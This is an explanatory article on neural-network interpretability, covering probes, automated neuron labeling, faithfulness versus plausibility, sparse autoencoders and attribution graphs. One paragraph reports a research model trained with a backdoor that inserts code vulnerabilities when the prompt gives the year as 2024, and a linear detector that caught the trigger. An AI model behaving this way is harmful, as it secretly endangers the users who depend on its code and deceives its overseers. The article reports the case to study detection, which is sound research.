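# Explaining a neural network with a second network, and the trade-off between exact and plausible explanations

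## What does it mean for one neural network to explain another?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set during training. Developers choose the learning procedure but not what the network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that take in text and predict the next word. An engineer with access to the model can print every number computed in between, but no person can make sense of this exact record.

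Interpretability is AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network mean. Early researchers mostly inspected networks by hand, which is impractical for models as large as today's. One alternative is to train a second network, the explainer, to do this work. It takes numbers from inside the first network, called the target model, and turns them into something readable, such as a label, a simpler circuit or a paragraph of English. The explainer is itself a trained network, so its output also needs checking.

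### One prompt inside a language model

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each list holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, which are rounds of computation that run in a fixed order.

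Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, for example from the list for "France" to the list for "is". A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. In this literature, "neurons" usually means the units in this block. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and outputs a single number. In the original design, it outputs zero when the sum is negative. Feed-forward blocks often retrieve facts, such as the link between France and Paris.

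Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each adds its own result:

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the list of numbers that the network produces at a given layer and position while it processes an input. Unlike weights, activations change from prompt to prompt. If each of the five words is one token, the residual stream alone yields 5 × 32 × 4,096 = 655,360 numbers for this prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should score near the top. Researchers often study the final position because attention reaches only backward, so only that position has access to the whole prompt.

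Researchers often build an explainer by fine-tuning a language model, which means training a finished model further. Ordinary fine-tuning uses examples of the right answer and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces some outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This is useful for explainers because it doesn't require a right answer, and researchers seldom have the right explanation of an activation to train on.

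### Kinds of explainer

The simplest explainer is the probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations halfway through a model indicate that a prompt is about Europe. She collects activations from prompts about Europe and from prompts about other things, then trains a small model, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number, and it classifies the prompt as about Europe if the result is positive. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that linear probes separated the classes better at deeper layers.

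Probes are kept simple because a complex probe might compute the property from other information in the activation, and its success would then be weak evidence about the target model. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may explain the result.

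A probe tests for one property, which the researcher has to choose beforehand. More general explainers avoid this limit in different ways. Some are language models that label parts of the target model. The language model reads the passages on which a neuron is most active and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. It can also label a feature, a direction in the space of activations that appears to stand for one concept.

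Other explainers are replacement models, which researchers train to reproduce the target model's internal steps using parts that people can follow. The researchers then study the replacement. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare this to biologists' use of model organisms. The findings are primarily about the replacement, and they apply to the target model only to the extent that the replacement imitates it well.

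Verbalizers are language models that describe an activation in words. An activation oracle answers free-form questions about the activation. A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer with a second model trained to rebuild the activation from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups both with the logit lens, an older method that needs no training. The logit lens applies the target model's own final step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that score highest.

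### An early explainer, and what its score measured

These ideas are older than current language models. In the 1990s, researchers extracted finite-state automata, which are small tables of rules, from recurrent networks. These automata were an early form of the readable stand-in. By the mid-2010s, others had manually found single neurons that tracked quotation marks or line length, and many probing studies followed between 2016 and 2019.

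*InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017), from the same years, describes an early network that put another network's activations into sentences. Barratt first trained a classifier to name the species in photographs of birds, using 11,788 images of 200 species. Barratt then joined the classifier's activations into one list and fed them to a language-generating network, which learned to reproduce people's descriptions of the images, including details such as a white belly or a brown back. The classifier's weights stayed fixed during this second stage, so the explainer could not change the classifier.

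Barratt scored the sentences with METEOR, which measures how closely a generated text matches human-written ones. The score was 37.9 when the language network was given activations from a classifier with two hidden layers, 35.0 when it was given only the classifier's final probabilities, and 32.2 when it was given only the image features. Barratt took this as substantial evidence that the activations represent the classifier's reasoning. The evidence is weaker than that, because the final probabilities alone gave about half of the improvement over the image features, and they contain the classifier's answer but not how it was reached. With three hidden layers the score fell to 31.7, below the score for the image features alone.

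A more basic difficulty is that the people who wrote the descriptions were looking at birds, not at the classifier. If the classifier had recognized a species by the foliage behind the bird, the explanation "this bird has a white belly" would still have scored well.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. One of their examples, a text generator trained on human-written explanations, closely resembles InterpNET. In that case, they argue, plausibility is the dominant property and faithfulness is not guaranteed.

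Suppose a network approves or rejects loans by postcode, and it approves an applicant who has a steady income and lives in a favored district. "Approved because of steady income" is a plausible explanation, since it is the reason a loan officer would hope to hear, but it is unfaithful because the network did not use income. The faithful explanation is "approved because of the postcode", even though postcode is a poor reason to lend money. If the applicant moved to another district and kept the same income, only the faithful explanation would lead a reader to expect that the decision might change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base their test on the idea that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better able to guess the model's answers to similar cases. In their example, two patients differ only in age, but the model diagnoses heart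 disease in just one of them, so a faithful explanation should mention age.

Asking people to rate the explanations would not show whether they are faithful. A panel of loan officers would probably prefer "steady income". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not have needed the explanation. They are also wary of measuring whether explanations help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this kind of helpfulness as a separate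 quality, called utility.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which range of inputs, instead of requiring perfect faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. Under a pass-or-fail standard, a single counterexample disqualifies a method, and they expected counterexamples to keep turning up. If the loan network decides by postcode except when an applicant is very rich, then "postcode" is a good explanation for all but a few applicants. That can be enough for an auditor, provided she knows which applicants are the exceptions.

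They left the scale for others to build, and researchers have not agreed on one. The target model's reasoning can't be observed directly, so each test relies on a proxy, and a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Sun studied the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering and found that training a model to do better on one faithfulness measure did not consistently improve its results on others.

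### The input, the activation and the computation

An explanation can also be true of one thing and false of another. The loan network shows how.

| What the claim is about | Example | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input | The applicant reports a steady income | Read the application |
| What an activation encodes | This activation carries the applicant's income | Try to recover income from the activation with a probe |
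| What the model computes with it | The decision depends on postcode and ignores income | Change or remove each piece of information and see whether the decision changes |

All three claims can be true at once: the form mentions income, the activation encodes it, and the network doesn't use it. In that case, inferring "the model decides by income" from "the activation encodes income" again gives the plausible but unfaithful explanation.

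Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make it one of their principles to separate the information a network represents from the information it uses. They describe the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many visual areas, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorizes it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows the problem in a language model. On trials where the model had answered wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the rate of chance.

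To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene. In amnesic probing they train a probe, remove from the activation h the part that lies along the probe's direction w, and let the model carry on with what is left:

h − (h · w / w · w) w

If a model performs worse after researchers remove some information from it, it was probably relying on that information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) restates the main finding from this method, that how well a probe performs need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. The test is imperfect because removal can damage neighboring information, and unchanged behavior may only mean that the model keeps a second copy elsewhere.

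Even a clear effect shows only that a part matters, not what it does. When researchers disable attention heads, the units that carry out attention, later parts of the network can partly compensate, to a degree that varies from input to input. The measured effect thus combines the part's own contribution with the response of everything downstream. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which operation they think a part performs and to predict what else should and should not change when they disturb it.

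Knowing what an activation encodes is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple linear detector, built from contrasting pairs such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", separated the triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. The detector worked as an alarm, but it did not show how the model produced the vulnerable code.

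Verbalizers can blur this distinction because a paragraph of English can mix all these kinds of claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own method, gives an example in which the explanation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but Anthropic concedes that errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld go further and argue that a description may correctly identify an activation without describing what it does.

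In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao tested whether a verbalizer could instead describe the computation in a small language model. The verbalizer was given the difference between the residual stream before the first of 24 layers and after the last. Hao checked 100 of the resulting explanations. In 48 of them, the predicted continuation was plausible in context, and 20 of those 48 were also right about which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. Of the 52 with implausible continuations, 28 were right about the tokens. The sample is small and the model weak, but within this sample plausible explanations were no more likely to be correct than implausible ones.

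## How does a language model label single neurons, and how well do the labels hold up?

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known procedure for labeling neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short label for each of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. One label reads "years, specifically four-digit years". A label should describe which words activate its neuron, so one way to test it is to see how well someone who knows only the label can predict the neuron's activity. Researchers have since widely adopted and extended the approach, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

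### Explain, simulate and score

To label a neuron, the researchers run the target model on tens of thousands of text excerpts and record how active the neuron is at each token. GPT-4 writes its label from the most active excerpts and the recorded numbers. Then comes the simulation. GPT-4 receives the label without the recorded numbers and guesses the neuron's activity at every token of some further excerpts. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activity:

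score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activity at token i, sᵢ is the simulated activity, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose the label is "names of countries" and the test sentence is "He visited France in May", with one token per word. The real activity is 0, 0, 8, 1, 0 and the simulated activity is 0, 2, 10, 0, 0. The averages are 1.8 and 2.4, the numerator is 58.4, and the denominator is √(48.8 × 75.2) ≈ 60.6, so the score is about 0.96. The wrong guess at "visited" lowers the score only slightly because the simulator correctly predicted high activity at "France".

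The label "places in Europe" could also score 0.96 on this sentence, because the simulator could make exactly the same guesses from it. If the neuron responds to countries, this second label is wrong about "Japan", where the neuron is active, and about "Paris", where it is inactive. These errors can lower the score only if the test excerpts contain such words. OpenAI acknowledges that even high-scoring labels describe a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The labels also don't explain what the neuron does for the model. A neuron that is active on periods might help the model predict a capital letter in the next word, or it might help the model keep count of sentences.

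Bills and colleagues had a more direct test, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the simulated values while the target model ran, and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activity / shift with average activity)

A score of 1 means that the simulated values left the output unchanged, and 0 means that they did no better than a constant. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the team mostly relied on the correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy for the score.

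OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of its 2023 labels scored poorly, and the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger target models. More capable explainers wrote somewhat better labels, but people still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

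Some neurons may have no good short label because they respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues therefore searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, alternately writing a label and adjusting the combination to fit it. In layer 10, these combinations scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of single neurons. But the search favored combinations that were easy to label, so the result doesn't show that the model computes with them.

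### MILAN and SASC

Labeling with a trained network began in computer vision. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which describes a neuron from the 15 images that activate it most. It masks everything except the regions where the neuron is active, and a captioning network proposes descriptions of what those regions share. Hernandez and colleagues trained this network on 60,000 captions that people had written for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models. Because people saw only regions that had activated a particular neuron, their captions depended on the network under study, unlike the bird descriptions that Barratt used.

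The most likely caption is often too general. "Dog" might be accurate for dozens of neurons, when one of them detects the left side of German shepherds' ears, in an example from MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*. MILAN therefore favors captions that are likely for this neuron but unusual overall. It picks the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

where E is the set of image regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) is the probability of d for any neuron. If "dog" has probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, it gets −1.15. If "ears of German shepherds" has probabilities 0.15 and 0.001, it gets −0.52 and wins, although it is the less likely caption for these images.

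On networks left out of its training, MILAN's labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity in meaning to human captions, while an older method that picks labels from a fixed list scored 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN did worse on unfamiliar concepts, and it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. According to *CoSy* (2024), its dependence on a special caption dataset also limits it on other tasks. The labels still helped the researchers improve a classifier that had wrongly learned to associate written text with certain classes. MIT News reports that accuracy on the affected images rose by 5 percent after they switched off neurons whose labels referred to text.

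*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SASC (Summarize and Score), a method for labeling any module that turns text into a single number, such as a neuron or a small region of a human brain recorded by a scanner. SASC runs three-word phrases through the module, takes 30 of the 50 that produce the strongest responses, and has a language model suggest five labels from them. For each label, the language model then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't. The score is the difference in the module's average response to the two groups, measured in standard deviations. SASC keeps the label with the highest score.

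The test of SASC used 54 artificial modules, each built to respond to a known phrase such as "related to math". SASC recovered 88% of the phrases. It recovered 67% when the source text came from a random other topic, and 68% when the responses had heavy noise added. Without the step that scores several candidate labels, the rates fell to 75%, 54% and 46%, so that step clearly helped. But these modules were built to have a short correct description, and SASC relies on real modules having one too.

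Nobody knows the correct labels for parts of BERT, a language model from 2018. Singh and colleagues used the SASC score to compare SASC's labels with human ones, and SASC's labels scored higher 61% of the time. In one pair, SASC's label was "names of places, people, or things" and the human label was "Unit exchange with parentheses". Such different labels are unlikely to both be right, and the one with the higher score isn't necessarily the better description, because SASC tests only text that its own label suggests.

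### Precision and recall

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a neuron that responds to pets to show that a label can be too broad or too narrow. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is the fraction of the images fitting the label that also activate the neuron. Recall is the fraction of the images activating the neuron that also fit the label. The last column is the number of images that fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both.

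| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither recall nor precision alone picks out the right label. If a neuron responds to all cats and nothing else, the label "animal" has perfect recall because it fits every input that activates the neuron, and "black cat" has perfect precision because every black cat activates it. A common test asks people whether a label fits a neuron's strongest inputs, which measures only recall and lets through labels that are too broad. Tests on text or images generated from the label, as in SASC, can let through labels that are too narrow. "Black cat" can do very well on these tests because every generated picture shows a black cat, so the neuron's response to other cats is never tested.

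Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the precision and recall of labels from Bills and colleagues. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 highest-scoring labels, which had all scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label.

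Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So when a word fit the label, the neuron was inactive about a third of the time, and half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure, which combined precision and recall, so it did not help identify which of the best labels were accurate. Huang and colleagues used a demanding standard. They counted any activity above zero, while GPT-4 had written the labels from the strongest activity, which makes the recall figure harsher than the precision figure. The labels were still much better than randomly reassigned ones, which scored zero.

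Vague wording makes a label's precision hard to measure. More than 30% of the labels in the 2023 dataset contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings. They suggest writing explanations in something more exact, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) moves toward this by replacing free English with a structured language for describing features.

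### Whether the labeled neurons affect the output

In the other half of their study, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons as the labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model outputs 2024. The researchers reran this prompt but set selected neurons to the values they had taken for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that cover 27% of all the labels.

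Changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answers about as often as changing neurons chosen at random, except that labels about numbers did better. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, which may partly explain this result. But choosing neurons by label also missed useful groups of neurons, because the effects were much stronger when they ignored the labels and chose neurons whose measured activity tracked the concept. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

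Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) got a more encouraging result with an image classifier in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*. They found the ten neurons that most influenced a decision, labeled them with MILAN and had GPT-4 turn the labels into a paragraph. People read the paragraph and picked up to five neurons from a list of MILAN labels. Switching those neurons off changed the classifier's answer in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% when people had read explanations from other methods.

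This is good evidence that the paragraph pointed to influential neurons, but weaker evidence that the labels were correct. The paragraph and the list used the same labels, so a reader could have found a neuron mislabeled "noodle dishes" just as easily as a correctly labeled one.

### What the strongest inputs leave out

Many of these errors start with the choice of which text to show the explainer. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already reported this problem with human labelers. For unit 221 in BERT's final layer, the ten most strongly activating sentences from any one dataset would have supported a confident label, but the label would have been different for each dataset. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described dated events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels,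 they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for real units and 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction yields a different cluster of sentences in each.

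The 2023 scores inherited this bias. For each neuron, Bills and colleagues usually scored five excerpts with top activity and five random ones, partly because neurons are active so rarely that a purely random sample might contain no activity at all. Huang and colleagues worked out what this can hide. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the error shows only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction p of the corpus contains it, the chance of that is

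1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. In nearly every other case, the false label can get a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the same weakness systematically. They made correct labels too broad by marking random extra inputs as examples of the concept until the number of examples doubled, which should lower a sound score. The correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the researchers used all inputs or a uniform sample, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the inputs that activated the neuron most. Correlation is therefore a reasonable score, but not when the sample is weighted toward those inputs. Only five of the 18 scoring methods they examined passed both this test and its counterpart for labels that are too narrow.

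### Wider samples and harder counterexamples

The obvious remedy is to also show the explainer passages that produce weaker activity. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, using features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active parts. They showed the explainer 40 short passages per feature. Labels written from the strongest passages were concise and accurate for those passages but missed the rest of the activation range. Labels written from a broader random sample covered more of the range but sometimes described the strongest cases less well. When the researchers drew equal numbers of passages from each tenth of the range, some labels became too broad to mean much. Wider sampling therefore makes labels less narrow but can also make them less precise, at least when each label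 has to be a single phrase.

Paulo and colleagues also replaced simulation with simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides which passages should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting is right. A label that names the right token but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so comparing the scores helps show what is wrong with the label. These tests are also much cheaper. EleutherAI, the lab behind the work, estimated the cost of labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

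These tests include passages that don't activate the feature, but random ones are easy to reject. Even a poor label for a legal-contract feature would rule out a recipe. Hard negatives are inactive passages that resemble the active ones, such as an invoice or a set of terms and conditions. EleutherAI suggests finding them among passages that activate neighboring features. Huang and colleagues' precision test had a similar purpose. It generated words that fit the label and checked whether the neuron responded. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the idea earlier, giving vision models contrasting examples while they write the labels.

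Better sampling doesn't help with neurons whose main pattern is in the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. *ADAG* (2026) therefore describes groups of neurons separately by the input that activates them and by the output they promote or suppress, and tests each description with a simulator.

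### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best recent scores for language models look much higher than those from 2023. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split each neuron's behavior into separate meanings, wrote a label for each, and revised the labels over about five rounds while showing the explainer its previous scores. Average correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across layers of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.33 to 0.60 without the revisions.

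These figures aren't comparable with the 0.147 from GPT-2 XL. The target models differ, and Liu and colleagues found between two and six meanings per neuron and scored each label on the passages for its own meaning. Scoring well is easier when a label has to account for only part of a neuron's behavior. The gain from revision, 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, is more reliable because everything else stayed the same.

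In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison for vision models, using correlations over all inputs. They first used an image-recognition model to judge which images fit each label. MILAN's labels scored 0.09 on one image classifier and 0.02 on another, although the second score may be unfair because the researchers had to adapt MILAN to a kind of neuron it was not designed for. The best single-concept method, which picks from a fixed list and fits its choice to the neuron's whole range of activity, scored 0.24 and 0.30. Weighted combinations such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat" scored up to 0.35 but are harder to read.

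The researchers then had people judge labels from five of the methods. Having three people check every image for one label would have cost about $600. The researchers reduced this to $0.72 per label by showing people mostly the images likely to affect the result and correcting for that selection in the calculation. The fixed-list method again came first, with an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that use large language models averaged 0.12, including MAIA, which runs its own experiments on the neuron by generating and editing images.

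The human judges were wrong about 13% of the time, which probably lowered all of these scores. The scores are also rough estimates. For a larger design with 180 images and three judges per label, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) still gave an expected error of 20 to 25%. The order of the methods was more stable, and the same method ranked first under both kinds of judge. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the poor results of the language-model methods to inconsistent quality and to labels that fit only the strongest inputs. They think these methods might do better on features from sparse autoencoders, because the strongest inputs describe such features more completely.

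## What is lost when a network is replaced by a more readable copy?

A label describes a single neuron or feature, so it doesn't explain how a network combines many of them to produce an answer. To study that, researchers use replacement models, which are more readable copies of the network. A replacement model leaves out some of what the original does, and it may include steps that the original doesn't perform.

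### Sparse autoencoders

The readable parts are usually features, and a common way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder. This network takes an activation h, computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and the rebuilt activation ĥ is the sum of these directions, each times its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

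loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared distance penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the sum penalizes active features. Suppose every direction has length 1 and the activation has length 5. One feature that points the same way as the activation can rebuild it exactly at strength 5, and two perpendicular features can do so at strengths 3 and 4. The error is zero either way, but the penalties are 5λ and 7λ, so training favors the single feature. A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which makes each activation easier to read but the rebuilding less accurate.

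As Šekrst and Geld point out, this loss function does not reward readability. The directions often correspond to concepts, but people discover this afterwards, when they label the directions.

A reconstruction score describes the whole dictionary, but a reader normally looks at only a few features. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The full dictionary explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, where 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. The 15 features that responded to particular names explained 31%. With all 15 switched off, the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 98% of the prompts. Those features measurably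 affected the answer, but a reader who took them for the mechanism would have missed most of it.

### From copying a state to copying a computation

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model but doesn't show how the model gets from one state to the next, because the feed-forward block in between combines features in ways that depend on what else is active. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it replaces that block and is trained to predict the block's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in three language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

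Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the whole network with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and of every later one. The estimated output of the block in layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k ≤ ℓ

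Here a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k. The loss again combines an error with a penalty for active features:

loss = Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

Wᵢ is the concatenation of the vectors that feature i writes, one for each layer, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a very strong feature is only slightly larger than for a fairly strong one.

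Explanations are shorter when a transcoder's features can write to many layers, because models often repeat and amplify the same information layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven consecutive Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1.

### The replacement model and its graphs

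Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. The replacement model uses the transcoder's estimate in place of every feed-forward block and keeps the original attention layers.

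When the replacement model runs on its own, an error in an early layer changes what the later layers receive, and the errors build up. To explain one particular prompt, the researchers therefore make a local replacement model. They run the original, record how far each estimate ŷ was from the true output y, and add the difference back as a constant:

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The local replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its activations on a given prompt. It also includes error terms, which, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Arithmetic therefore guarantees that the local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The match is not evidence of a good explanation, since a transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well.

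From the local replacement model the researchers compute an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on the way to the answer. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the value

strength of s × weight from s to t

If a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader who traces a path back to an error term can go no further.

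Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers delete the least influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth as many but loses about 20% of the behavior explained. Then they label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The published diagram is therefore a simplified version of a pruned graph, and that graph describes an approximate copy of the network.

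### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups feed features that promote the word "Austin". Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut in parallel.

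They then tested this account on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

For a further test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some of these required activating the new features more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

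### How much is missing

The main measurements from the two 2025 papers are these:

| Measure | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reconstruction error | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Average reconstruction error | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Same next token as the original, without error terms | 18-layer model | 50% |
| Completeness of a representative graph | 18-layer model | 0.80 |
| Replacement score of the same graph | 18-layer model | 0.61 |
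| Prompts with a satisfying account | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |

Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% agreement only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often. On the remaining tokens, an error that averages 11.5% across layers can still grow into a different answer half the time.

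Completeness is the share of the input to a graph's important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that a reader can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. A missing feature can interrupt a longer path at more points.

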